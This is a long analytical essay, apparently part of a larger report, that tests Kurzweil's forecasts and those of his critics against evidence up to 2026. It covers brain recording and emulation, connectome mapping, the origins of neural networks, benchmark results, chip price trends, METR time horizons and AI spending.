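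Zanichelli and colleagues report that the number of neurons researchers can record at once has doubled roughly every five years, and has grown faster since optical methods arrived. If the number kept doubling every five years from today's one million, researchers could record all 70 million neurons of a mouse brain in about 31 years and all 86 billion of a human brain in about 82.

Counting neurons alone overstates what optical methods can do, since two measurements per second miss most of a neuron's activity. A better measure multiplies the number of neurons by the measurements per second. By that measure, Zanichelli and colleagues find a roughly hundredfold improvement since 2008, or one doubling every two and a half years. Over the longer period since the 1980s, the State of Brain Emulation Report gives a fivefold gain per decade, or one doubling every 4.3 years. Schons assumes that a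 complete recording needs 200 measurements per second from every neuron, or 14 billion per second for a mouse. The largest recording so far supplies 2 million per second, which is too few by a factor of 7,000. Closing that gap would take 33 years at the faster rate and 55 at the slower one.

Such extrapolations are probably too optimistic for mammals, because known physical limits will stop the growth. Brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can pick out single cells only in the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Electrodes go deeper, but each one damages the tissue it passes through, which limits how many can be added. Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording at the level of single neurons to remain infeasible in mice for the foreseeable future and in humans permanently.

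Modellers of a mammal's brain will therefore have to infer how most neurons behave from their shape, connections and molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning to do this in flies and fish, where researchers can measure both structure and activity in the same animal. No one knows whether what they learn will apply to a cortex.

### Markram's ten-year forecast

One attempt to build a human brain in a computer has missed its deadline. Henry Markram started the Blue Brain project at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne in 2005 to simulate pieces of rat cortex in great detail. In a 2009 talk in Oxford, he said his field could build a human brain within ten years. In January 2013, the European Commission chose his larger plan, the Human Brain Project, as a flagship project, with up to €1 billion in planned funding over a decade.

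In July 2014 more than 150 neuroscientists sent the Commission an open letter, which eventually gathered about 800 signatures. They considered the project too narrow and badly governed, and threatened to boycott it. The leadership had just dropped much of the research on cognition from the core programme, and many critics also thought the plans to simulate a brain were premature. In 2015 a mediation committee largely agreed with the critics. The project replaced the small executive board to which Markram belonged, and shifted its main effort from simulating a brain to building shared databases and software for brain research.

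The project ended in September 2023 after spending about €600 million. It produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, new kinds of brain-inspired computer and a research platform called EBRAINS. Its researchers also built models of individual patients' brains, which French hospitals tested as a guide to epilepsy surgery. It did not produce a working simulation of a human brain, which Markram had forecast would exist by 2019.

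Computing power was not Blue Brain's main limitation. The project simulated 31,000 detailed neurons in 2015 and 4.2 million in its last major model, published in 2024, so the number doubled about every fifteen months. But it had no connectome of the tissue. Its software placed copies of known neurons in a virtual block of cortex, connected them where their branches came close, and removed connections until their density matched measurements. Zanichelli and colleagues cite the neuroscientist Yves Frégnac's criticism that the result is realistic only in a statistical sense.

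The same problem affects a human-scale simulation. Researchers led from Fudan University in Shanghai ran a model with 86 billion simple neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics processors at roughly a hundredth of natural speed. They estimated its wiring from scans of a living person that showed tissue in blocks no smaller than three millimetres on each side. The data needed to connect the neurons correctly covers less than a millionth of a human brain.

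Forecasters in the field now start with smaller animals. Schons expects an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons within three to eight years, of a mouse brain in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and of a human brain by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years, and the first emulations would not copy a particular person. The Allen Institute, which Paul Allen founded, said in May 2026 that human brain emulation was probably a few decades away. That estimate isn't independent, because one of the institute's scientists helped write the 2025 survey, but it is far more hopeful than Allen's own view in 2011. A fly or zebrafish emulation that passes strict tests by 2034 would be the first real evidence for the mouse and human dates.

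### Kurzweil's scanning forecasts

| Forecast | Made in | Record by October 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete map of a human brain's neurons and synapses becomes possible in the 2020s | 2001 | Less than a millionth imaged | Almost certain to fail |
| The resolution of brain scanning doubles every year | 2005 | About every four years in living people | Wrong |
| Brain databases double in size every year | 2005 | Recent scans have grown at least that fast | Roughly right |
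| Brain-scanning nanobots become viable by 2030 | 2001 | No device that could map a brain from its capillaries | Very unlikely |

Kurzweil's forecast of database size has held up best. A zebrafish scan published in 2017 took up 2.7 trillion bytes, and the human sample of 2024 took up about 520 times as much, or nine doublings in seven years. The comparison is loose because the two teams worked at different resolutions, but it gives no reason to think his forecast was too optimistic.

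He was much too optimistic about scanners that leave the brain intact. Around 2005, a good magnetic resonance scan of a living person had voxels of about one cubic millimetre. In 2024, French researchers published scans from a far stronger magnet with voxels of 0.04 cubic millimetres, a 25-fold improvement, or one doubling every four years. Each of these voxels still contains about 600 neurons. If resolution had doubled every year, even measured by volume, the voxels would have shrunk to 12 micrometres across, small enough to show individual cell bodies.

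Kurzweil also underestimated the detail that a destructive scan requires. In 2001 he thought a resolution of 200 nanometres was nearly enough. Tracing neurons needs voxels of 10 to 20 nanometres, which means 1,000 to 8,000 times as many voxels for the same tissue. If he had been right about the resolution, his forecast for the 2020s would look much better. A group of Asian and Australian laboratories plans to map a human brain with X-rays at 300 nanometres and has reached a speed of one cubic millimetre per minute. At that speed, imaging a whole brain would take a little over two years. The scan would show cells and long-distance fibres but not synapses.

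Kurzweil could still appeal to the Human Genome Project, which also seemed hopelessly slow until shortly before it finished. If the imaged share of the human brain doubled every year from the 2024 sample onward, researchers would finish in 2044, or around 2054 if only proofread neurons counted. Doubling at that rate could therefore still produce a complete map in the 21st century, but later than the decade Kurzweil named.

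## Whether machine intelligence requires understanding the brain

Slow brain mapping delays machine intelligence only if engineers need to know how the brain works. Kurzweil and his critics largely assumed that they do. Allen and Greaves wrote that advanced software had to wait for a science of human cognition. They doubted that anyone would build intelligence from scratch first because, as AI Impacts reconstructs their argument, they saw no exponential improvement in AI research.

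In his 2005 book, Kurzweil expected engineers to combine the brain's principles of operation with other methods from AI research. By 2024 his emphasis had changed. He still describes the neural networks behind recent AI as re-creating the powers of the neocortex, but he credits their success to many layers, cheap computing and large amounts of training data. He considers it an advantage that people can use them to solve problems "without understanding them". He still expects AI to pass the Turing test by 2029, although nobody has finished reverse-engineering the brain, which he once expected to happen first.

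### Copying cells without a theory of thought

One way round the premise is to copy a brain without explaining it. The economist Robin Hanson suggested this in a reply to Linden on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Hanson answered that an emulator doesn't need to solve the mysteries of consciousness, perception and decision, on which Linden expected slow progress. It is enough to have a good model of each kind of cell, meaning a rule f that gives the cell's output signals and its next internal state:

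(output, new state) = f(input, current state)

With these rules and a scan of how the cells connect, a computer could run the whole network. Hanson also asked Linden to quantify his pessimism. For example, if neuroscientists had come 20 percent of the way and were advancing 5 percent per decade, they would need another 160 years. He wanted a separate estimate for the narrower goal of modelling cells.

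Reverse-engineering the brain can at least be broken into a finite list of tasks. In 2023 Kimberly Siletti and colleagues sorted the cells of the human brain by gene activity into 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters. If each subcluster needed its own rule, a team that worked out one a week would take about 64 years, but ten teams could finish in about six and a half. The search for a theory of thought is harder to divide among laboratories.

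Nobody knows which details an emulation's rules can leave out. Kurzweil himself raised this problem in 2005, when he wrote that copying a brain without understanding its overall plan was possible in theory but "unlikely to work" in practice. Researchers would have to know, for instance, whether only the total amount of a molecule at a synapse matters or whether its position and shape matter too. He thought they could confirm their choices only by building a simulation that passed the Turing test, so he placed uploading at the end of the 2030s, about a decade after he expected a machine to pass.

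Kurzweil asks for too much here, because researchers can test a cell model against living cells without any theory of thought. But each test covers only the conditions and duration of the experiment. A neuron responds within milliseconds, but its synapses strengthen or weaken over minutes and hours, and it gains and loses synapses over days. The methods that show every synapse destroy the tissue, so nobody can map a piece of brain, let it learn for a day and map it again. A model that left out the molecules behind the slow changes might pass every short test and then fail to learn.

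Cannon expected better scanners to capture the brain's activity as well as its structure, and pointed to functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood oxygen in a living brain. According to Kurzweil's 2005 book, the technique had a spatial resolution of one to three millimetres and a time resolution of a few seconds. A cube of human cortex three millimetres across contains more than 400,000 neurons, so researchers can't work out the rule for any one neuron from their averaged signal.

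If Hanson is right, emulating a human brain doesn't require a theory of thought, but it still requires a great deal of cell biology. Emulation also wouldn't produce machine intelligence soon, since even hopeful forecasters don't expect a human emulation before the late 2040s.

### Abilities nobody designed

Training, the other way to build machine intelligence without understanding the brain, has worked much sooner. It replaced an approach in which programmers wrote down the rules an expert would follow. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, used hundreds of such rules to diagnose infections, and in a 1979 evaluation it did at least as well as the doctors. But Kurzweil says these programs ran into a "complexity ceiling", where correcting one mistake caused several others. A set of n rules has 2ⁿ − 1 possible combinations, which is 1,023 for ten rules and more than 10³⁰ for a hundred. Even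 if very few combinations cause trouble, programmers eventually create more errors than they fix.

This ceiling resembles the complexity brake, which Allen and Greaves had good reason to expect in software that people write by hand. A trained network avoids it because nobody has to write the rules.

A language model begins as a network with billions of adjustable weights, set at random. Engineers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the network predict the next token in a passage. The network assigns a probability to every possible token. Its error is L = −log₂p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct one. That is three bits if p was 1/8, and one bit if p was 1/2. A procedure called backpropagation then calculates how a small change in each weight w would affect the error, and the computer adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it:

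new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes with that weight, and η is a small number that sets the step size. The computer repeats this over trillions of tokens.

Engineers choose the network's layout, the training text and the measure of error, but they don't program in grammar, chemistry or arithmetic. A network that can add will predict what follows "48 + 35 =" better than one that can't, so training favours weights that produce correct sums. In a later stage, engineers set problems whose answers a computer can check, such as writing a program that passes a test, and adjust the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

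Neel Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 that training can produce unexpected methods. They trained a small network to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. At first it memorised its examples, and much later it began to answer new ones correctly. When the researchers analysed the network, they found that it had learned a correct method that they had not designed. It represented the numbers as angles on a circle and added them by rotation.

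Training also produced results sooner than people who knew the brain well had expected. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, who studies both AI and the brain at MIT, said that building a machine able to describe the content of a picture would require another cycle of basic research. He thought it was at least twenty years away. According to Kurzweil, Google presented a system that could do it the following month.

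### What the networks owe to neuroscience

Artificial neural networks began as models of the brain. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a simplified neuron that fires when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. Frank Rosenblatt later built the Perceptron, a machine with one trainable layer of such units. When Kurzweil visited him in 1964, it could recognise printed letters but often failed if the size or font changed.

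In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a Perceptron can't determine whether a drawing is all in one piece. A smaller example shows the weakness of a single layer. Suppose a unit with weights a and b and threshold θ has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should fire only when exactly one of them is 1. The unit must fire for either input alone, so a > θ and b > θ. It must not fire when both inputs are 0, so θ ≥ 0. But then a + b > 2θ ≥ θ, so the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are 1.

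An extra layer solves the problem. One unit detects whether at least one input is on, another detects whether both are on, and a third fires when the first unit is on and the second is off. Rosenblatt told Kurzweil that more layers would also help the Perceptron handle new fonts, but he died in 1971 without testing the idea. Engineers still needed a practical way to set the weights in all the layers, and backpropagation, a method based on calculus, gave them one. Kurzweil noted in 2005 that backpropagation is not a plausible account of how brains learn, because brains don't appear to have the backward connections it would need. Some neuroscientists are looking for an approximation that living neurons could carry out.

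| Ingredient of modern AI | Main origin | Debt to brain research |
|---|---|---|
| Units that add up weighted inputs | McCulloch and Pitts's simplified neuron, 1943 | Direct |
| Layers that detect increasingly complex features in pictures | Hubel and Wiesel's studies of the visual cortex, through Kunihiko Fukushima's network of 1980 | Direct |
| Learning from reward | Experiments on animal learning, and control theory | Partial |
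| Backpropagation | Calculus and control theory, popular from 1986 | Little |
| Attention, which lets a network weigh distant words in a text | Machine translation, 2014 to 2017 | Little beyond the name |
| Graphics processors and web text | Video games and the internet | None |

Artificial intelligence has borrowed ideas directly from brain research, but those ideas come from experiments and models that predate 1970, and none of them required a connectome or a theory of cognition. Kurzweil had expected engineers to draw on detailed models of several hundred brain regions, but the builders of language models used almost no such models.

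Engineering has also supplied models for neuroscientists to study, the reverse of the order that Kurzweil, Allen and Greaves had in mind. In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues compared artificial networks with recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys. The networks that were best at recognising objects also best predicted the neurons' responses, although the researchers had not fitted them to the recordings.

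### Hard tests in 2026

The trained networks of 2026 do well on tests designed to be out of reach. FrontierMath Tier 4, from the research group Epoch AI, consists of research-level mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small games without instructions, so players must experiment to learn what the controls do and how to win. People can solve all of the games. The table compares the best scores when each test came out with those of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026.

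| Test | Best score at launch | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5 percent, July 2025 | 97.6 percent |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard software | 0.5 percent, March 2026 | 62.7 percent |
| ARC-AGI-3, with OpenAI's memory features | – | 99.9 percent |

The two mathematics scores come from slightly different tests. The first is for 50 original problems and the second for 43 in a corrected set, which Epoch AI published in June 2026 after finding errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. OpenAI also helped pay for FrontierMath and has had access to many of the problems, so its scores call for some caution. Still, errors in the original set can't account for a rise from 5 to 97.6 percent. The technology outlet QbitAI reported in September, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, that Astra had since solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch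 considered the test exhausted.

The same model produced both ARC-AGI-3 results on the same day. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation treats the lower score, 62.7 percent, as the fair one for comparing Astra with other models. The higher score depends on features OpenAI designed to manage which information stays available to the model during a long game. The foundation says it is not claiming that Astra has artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning the ability to match people at most intellectual work.

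Open-ended research remains harder for AI. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' own authors rejected both results. Two cases with an earlier model prove little about Astra, but they show why a high score on problems with checkable answers is weak evidence of ability on work where someone has to judge whether a result is worth having.

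### The case against language models

Yann LeCun, who developed the layered image networks in the 1980s, told the French magazine Alliancy in September 2026 that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He thinks that text contains too little information about how the physical world behaves, and that a machine must first learn this, mainly from video, so that it can predict the consequences of its actions.

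LeCun supports the point with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimates that the optic nerves carry about two million bytes per second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

That is roughly as much data as all the text used to train a large language model. But much visual input repeats what the eye received a moment earlier, and children who are blind from birth still learn to speak and reason. The calculation therefore shows that vision supplies a lot of data, but not that intelligence depends on it.

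A person learns from far fewer words, and with far less energy, than a large language model. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models of 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, or more than 100,000 times as many words. A brain uses about 20 watts, or 3.5 megawatt-hours over twenty years. Meta reported 30.8 million hours of processor time for its largest Llama 3.1 model, on chips rated at 700 watts. That comes to about 21,600 megawatt-hours, some 6,000 times as much as the brain, not counting cooling.

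These comparisons leave out evolution, which did much of the brain's learning in advance, and the fact that a company can copy a trained model to millions of users. Even so, brains show that far more efficient learning is possible. That is a good reason to study them, but it doesn't prove that engineers must. They can get the same ability by using more data and electricity, as long as supplies last, or find an efficient method of their own.

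Marcus instead has argued since his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* that networks are unreliable on cases unlike their training examples, and that AI also needs explicit symbols and rules. According to the Spanish newspaper Expansión, he disputed in September 2026 that Astra amounts to AGI. Astra's score of 62.7 percent on unfamiliar games counts against the stronger versions of his argument. But ordinary software around the network raised the score to 99.9 percent, which fits his view that the best systems will be hybrids.

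Neither LeCun nor Marcus says that engineers must wait for a science of the brain, but Zador comes closer to saying so. In 2023 he and more than twenty colleagues, including Sejnowski and LeCun, called for more research that joins neuroscience and AI. They proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to match the skills of a real one. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam. They argue that language and logic rest on older abilities to perceive and move, which evolution refined for hundreds of millions of years and which AI still lacks. Engineers can test this argument by training robots without new ideas from neuroscience. If those robots learn to handle unfamiliar places as well as animals do, the argument will have failed, much as the 2011 argument did for mathematics.

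### What remains of the 2011 argument

Allen and Greaves were wrong to think that advanced software requires a prior scientific understanding of human cognition. Engineers have built programs that solve research-level mathematics problems without that understanding. A defender could reply that Allen and Greaves meant software good enough for a singularity, which does not exist. But they presented the lack of a theory of cognition as an obstacle to the whole enterprise, and AI research has advanced a long way without one. They said the singularity would not arrive by 2045, which is still an open question.

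Their argument holds up much better for the brain itself. Neuroscience has not accelerated as massively as they said Kurzweil's schedule required, and scientists still lack most of the rules needed to turn a scan into a working emulation.

The trained networks are themselves poorly understood. Kurzweil acknowledges that a network can give a correct answer without anyone being able to explain how, and that this matters in medicine and law enforcement. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. They found one pathway that estimates the sum and another that works out the last digit. When they asked the model for its method, it instead described carrying the one, as schoolchildren do. The researchers said their technique gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

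Like Jonas and Kording's microprocessor, these networks support Linden's distinction between data and insight, since researchers can record everything in them and still can't explain most of what they do. But they also contradict Allen and Greaves's argument, because people built and used them without that understanding.

Kurzweil didn't expect this order of events either. When a critic compared brain researchers to a boy trying to improve a watch he had taken apart, Kurzweil replied in 2005 that scientists would analyse each stage in detail before going on to the next. AI companies have instead repeatedly built larger networks before anyone could explain the previous ones.

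## How the computing and AI trends have held up against the forecasts

AI companies could keep building larger networks because computing kept getting cheaper, the trend Kurzweil was surest of. The curve he fitted in 2001 gives a checkable value for every year. For 2023 it gives 1.1 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000, with that amount doubling every eleven months.

### The price of a calculation

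The result of the check depends on what counts as a calculation. A chip can multiply far more short numbers per second than long, more precise ones. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts only operations on 32-bit numbers, which are accurate to about seven digits, to make old and new processors comparable. Neural networks can often work with 16 or 8 bits. Kurzweil wrote that his values from 2000 onward assume the less demanding calculations of neural networks, so the shorter formats are the fairer test of his curve.

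The table shows the peak speed per $1,000 of two Nvidia products in 2023. The H100, then the leading chip for training AI, cost about $30,000, according to Epoch AI. The RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, had a list price of $1,599.

| Product and number format | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Year the 2001 curve reached this | Shortfall in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 32-bit | 2.2 × 10¹² | 2011 | 4,800-fold |
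| H100, 16-bit | 3.3 × 10¹³ | 2015 | 330-fold |
| H100, 8-bit | 6.6 × 10¹³ | 2016 | 160-fold |
| RTX 4090, 32-bit | 5.2 × 10¹³ | 2016 | 210-fold |
| RTX 4090, 8-bit | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 2019 | 26-fold |

The curve is too high in every row. Inflation accounts for a little of the gap. About $1,770 in 2023 bought as much as $1,000 in 2000, so correcting for inflation would reduce each shortfall by less than half. Kurzweil's own figure from 2024 of half a trillion calculations per second for a dollar is 1/46 of the value on his curve for that year.

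Most of the gap opened well before the current AI boom. In Epoch AI's data on graphics processors, speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years from 2006 to 2021, for a total of about six doublings. The curve predicted nearly fifteen over the same period.

For recent years, Epoch AI avoids the problem of number formats by multiplying each chip's operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. By this measure, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49 percent more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, a doubling every 1.7 years. $1,000 bought about 3.5 × 10¹³ 16-bit calculations per second at the start of 2023 and 8.8 × 10¹³ at the end of 2025. The forecast curve rose much faster over those three years, so the shortfall grew from about 300-fold to more than 1,000-fold.

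Progress was also uneven. Performance per dollar rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But the $1,999 RTX 5090, the gaming card that replaced the 4090 in January 2025, delivered only about 1 percent more performance per dollar in either format. On the curve, performance per dollar would have risen more than fivefold in that time.

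Kurzweil's forecasts for a brain's worth of computing did better than the curve. He expected a supercomputer to reach 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2010. China's Tianhe-2 passed that speed on the standard test in June 2013, three years late. He expected $1,000 to buy the same speed by about 2023, but the gaming card was still 48 times too slow then. By 2024 Kurzweil was using a figure of 10¹⁴, which the card does pass, so this forecast succeeded only if one accepts a target 200 times lower than the original.

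### Moore's law after 2019

Kurzweil was too optimistic about the price of computing but too pessimistic about transistors. Transistor counts kept rising after 2019, when he expected Moore's law to end, although manufacturers now shrink transistors more slowly. Nvidia's largest chips are easy to compare because they all cover about 800 square millimetres, close to the most that a chipmaking machine can print in one piece. The A100 of 2020 had 54 billion transistors. Each of the two pieces of silicon in a Blackwell processor of 2024 had 104 billion, slightly less than double. Nvidia kept to the old pace only by joining two pieces together, and the second piece adds to the cost, so the buyer's gain is smaller than the increase in transistors.

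Chip designers made up some of the difference. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman reports that the speed of AI chips in 16-bit operations rises by 36 percent a year. Rahman credits better manufacturing, including higher transistor counts, and designs specialised for AI. Shorter number formats brought further gains. The H100 is thirty times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 32-bit numbers, partly because it has special circuits for short numbers. Engineers can't repeat these gains for long, because 8 bits can be halved only three more times before reaching a single bit.

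The sixth paradigm that Kurzweil expected, computing in three dimensions, has arrived mainly in memory. Flash memory chips have hundreds of layers, and AI processors sit beside stacks of memory. The circuits that calculate are still mostly flat, so engineers have prolonged the fifth paradigm instead of replacing it.

### How far to trust an exponential

Kurzweil's failed curve doesn't mean that exponential forecasts are useless. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, took the past prices of 53 technologies, pretended not to know what came next, and tested how well a simple extrapolation would have done. They assume that the logarithm of the price, y, follows a random walk with drift:

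yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here μ is the average yearly change and nₜ is a random shock with a typical size of K. The shocks accumulate, so after a bad year, a technology continues from its new level instead of returning to its old trend line.

A forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. The forecast can go wrong because of the shocks still to come, which contribute K²τ to the variance of the error. It can also go wrong because the estimate of μ is slightly off, and that mistake grows with every year, contributing K²τ²/m. Together they give

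variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

Suppose the typical shock is 10 percent (K = 0.1) and the forecaster has five yearly changes to work from. One year ahead, the variance is 0.01 × 1.2, so the typical error is 0.11 on the logarithmic scale, or about 12 percent. Twenty years ahead, the variance is 0.01 × (20 + 80) and the typical error is 1.0, so the forecast price could easily be too high or too low by a factor of 2.7. With twenty yearly changes to work from, that factor falls to 1.9.

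Even these figures are somewhat optimistic. Good years tend to follow good years, and Farmer and Lafond had to allow for this to match the errors they observed. The forecaster must usually estimate K as well. According to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), estimating K multiplies the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K, by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 when m is 5.

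Trends can hold for decades, but they differ greatly between technologies. Solar panels became about 2,330 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013, while the price of coal showed no long-term trend over 150 years and nuclear electricity became two or three times as expensive. Farmer and Lafond also note that computing appeared to accelerate over long periods, which agrees with the upward bend in Kurzweil's twentieth-century data.

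He went wrong by assuming that the bend would continue. The figures in the table fit plain exponential growth but not double exponential growth. Doubling his curve's value for 2000, 2.5 billion calculations per second, every eighteen months, which Farmer and Lafond give as the usual rule for computer speed, gives 1.0 × 10¹⁴ for 2023. Both 8-bit figures are within a factor of about four of that, which is a good result after 23 years.

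The cause of such a trend is harder to identify. Moore's law, applied to prices, relates cost to time. Wright's law relates it to experience, with cost falling by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues compared six such rules on 62 technologies. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their finding that Wright's law forecasts best, with Moore's law "not far behind". If cumulative production Q grows as e^(gt) and cost falls as Q^(−w), then cost falls as e^(−wgt), and the two rules give the same prediction. They would differ if annual production stopped growing, because the price would then fall more and more slowly under Wright's law but at the same rate as before under Moore's law.

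### The length of tasks an AI can do

Kurzweil's critics said that cheap computing would not produce ability on its own, so a fair test of the forecasts also needs a measure of ability. The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. METR records how long skilled people take to complete software tasks, then has AI systems try the same tasks. A system's time horizon is the human completion time for tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing.

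Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out the calculation. If p is the chance that a system completes a task that takes a person time t, METR fits

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂t

where α measures the system's ability and β how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. At p = ½ the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β).

GPT-4's time horizon in 2023 was about four minutes. How fast time horizons have grown since then depends on the period and the tasks measured. The table combines METR's first estimate with the estimates METR (2026) published in January.

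| Period | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | Original set | About 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Since 2023 | Original set | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | Enlarged set | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | Enlarged set | 89 days | 17-fold |

The two middle rows cover the same period, but the doubling time fell by a fifth because the new tasks changed METR's estimates. They lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent. A forecaster who extends such a trend for several years should expect an error of at least a fifth in the growth rate, even without any change in AI itself.

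Nguyen and Fithian found another weakness when they reanalysed the results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. For AI, tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes, but above half an hour difficulty rises steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This makes some of the growth in 2023 and 2024 less impressive than it looks. It doesn't explain the growth since then, from about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview about thirteen months later.

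METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls time horizons above 16 hours unreliable. A time horizon is the task length at which a system fails half the time, and estimating it requires plenty of tasks that the system fails. The best systems now complete nearly all of METR's tasks, so their estimates depend on a few very long ones. The human completion times are also less certain for 29 percent of the tasks, because METR used an expert's estimate instead of timing a successful attempt.

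In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but AI systems remain weaker where success is a matter of judgement. METR also asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

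### The same progress on two scales

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many AI tests into one score. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023 and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. Since 2024 the best score has risen linearly, by roughly 15 points a year. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports a rule of thumb that about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon, measured at 80 percent success instead of 50.

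Fifteen points a year then means three doublings, or eightfold growth. In the example below, a system starts with a score of 150 and a time horizon of one hour.

| Year | Index | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 1 hour |
| 1 | 165 | 8 hours |
| 2 | 180 | 64 hours |
| 3 | 195 | 512 hours |

The index behaves like α in METR's formula. Adding a fixed amount to α multiplies 2^(α/β) by a fixed factor, so linear growth in index points corresponds to exponential growth in hours of work. People who call AI progress steady and people who call it explosive may be describing the same systems. Neither scale is more correct, although hours of work are easier to interpret than points.

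The choice of scale also affects which curve seems to fit. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's data up to November 2025 and found that its midpoint had already passed, on 6 June 2025. They minimised the squared error in the time horizon, so the few most recent systems almost entirely determined the fit. METR fits the logarithm of the time horizon, which gives a doubling from two seconds to four seconds the same weight as one from two hours to four hours.

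An S-curve's ceiling is twice its height at the midpoint. On METR's original tasks, the best systems of April and August 2025 had time horizons of about one and a half hours and just over two hours, so a midpoint in that period would put the ceiling at three to five hours. A few months later, Mythos reached at least 16 hours on an enlarged task set. The added tasks explain part of the difference, but even if they raised the ceiling by 55 percent, as they raised GPT-5's score, it would still be under eight hours.

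Ge and colleagues had warned that they were offering an alternative to METR's trend, not a rigorous forecast. They also proposed a model that multiplies two S-curves, one for basic language ability and one for step-by-step reasoning. It resembles Kurzweil's series of paradigms, except that the series ends unless someone makes another breakthrough. The model matched METR's trend until about July 2026 and levelled off afterwards. METR's November results count against it, at least for tasks with answers a computer can check.

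### Tests and real work

Naam mainly objects that both scales overstate what AI can do in practice. Using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own researchers' use of AI, he estimates that the time horizon at 80 percent success is about 16 minutes of human work at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates from the capabilities index are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

Part of the gap arises because METR measures how long a generally skilled programmer takes, while someone who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. Real requests can also be vague or impossible, and Naam allowed for this in OpenAI's figures.

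A low level can still rise quickly, though. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, the share of research tasks that AI agents completed alone rose from 23 to 46 percent for two- to four-hour tasks and from 13 to 35 percent for four- to eight-hour tasks. Putting these four percentages into METR's formula gives a 50 percent time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, or one doubling every five months. This is a rough calculation, and researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. Naam finds that the time horizon grows much more slowly at 80 percent success, so the agents may be improving faster at occasionally finishing long tasks than at reliably finishing short ones.

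### How much of the growth is spending

Time horizons and index scores measure output, but the inputs have also grown exponentially. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10²³ calculations, and outside estimates for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 are around 5 × 10²⁶. That is roughly fourfold growth a year, or two doublings. The time horizon doubled 1.7 times a year at METR's original rate, so each doubling came with slightly more than one doubling of training computation, even though researchers were also improving their methods.

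Most of this extra computing came from higher spending rather than cheaper chips. In Epoch AI's data, inflation-adjusted spending on AI chips rose from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, while performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold. Together, these increases raised the computing power companies bought each quarter 40-fold. Spending accounted for four doublings and performance per dollar for 1.3.

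Kurzweil expected spending to grow, but in his law of accelerating returns he attributes progress mainly to better tools, and most of the growth here came from buyers spending more. Spending also can't keep growing this fast. It grew about 2.7-fold a year, and at that rate total spending on AI chips would exceed the world's economic output in a little over six years.

### Slowing down or speeding up

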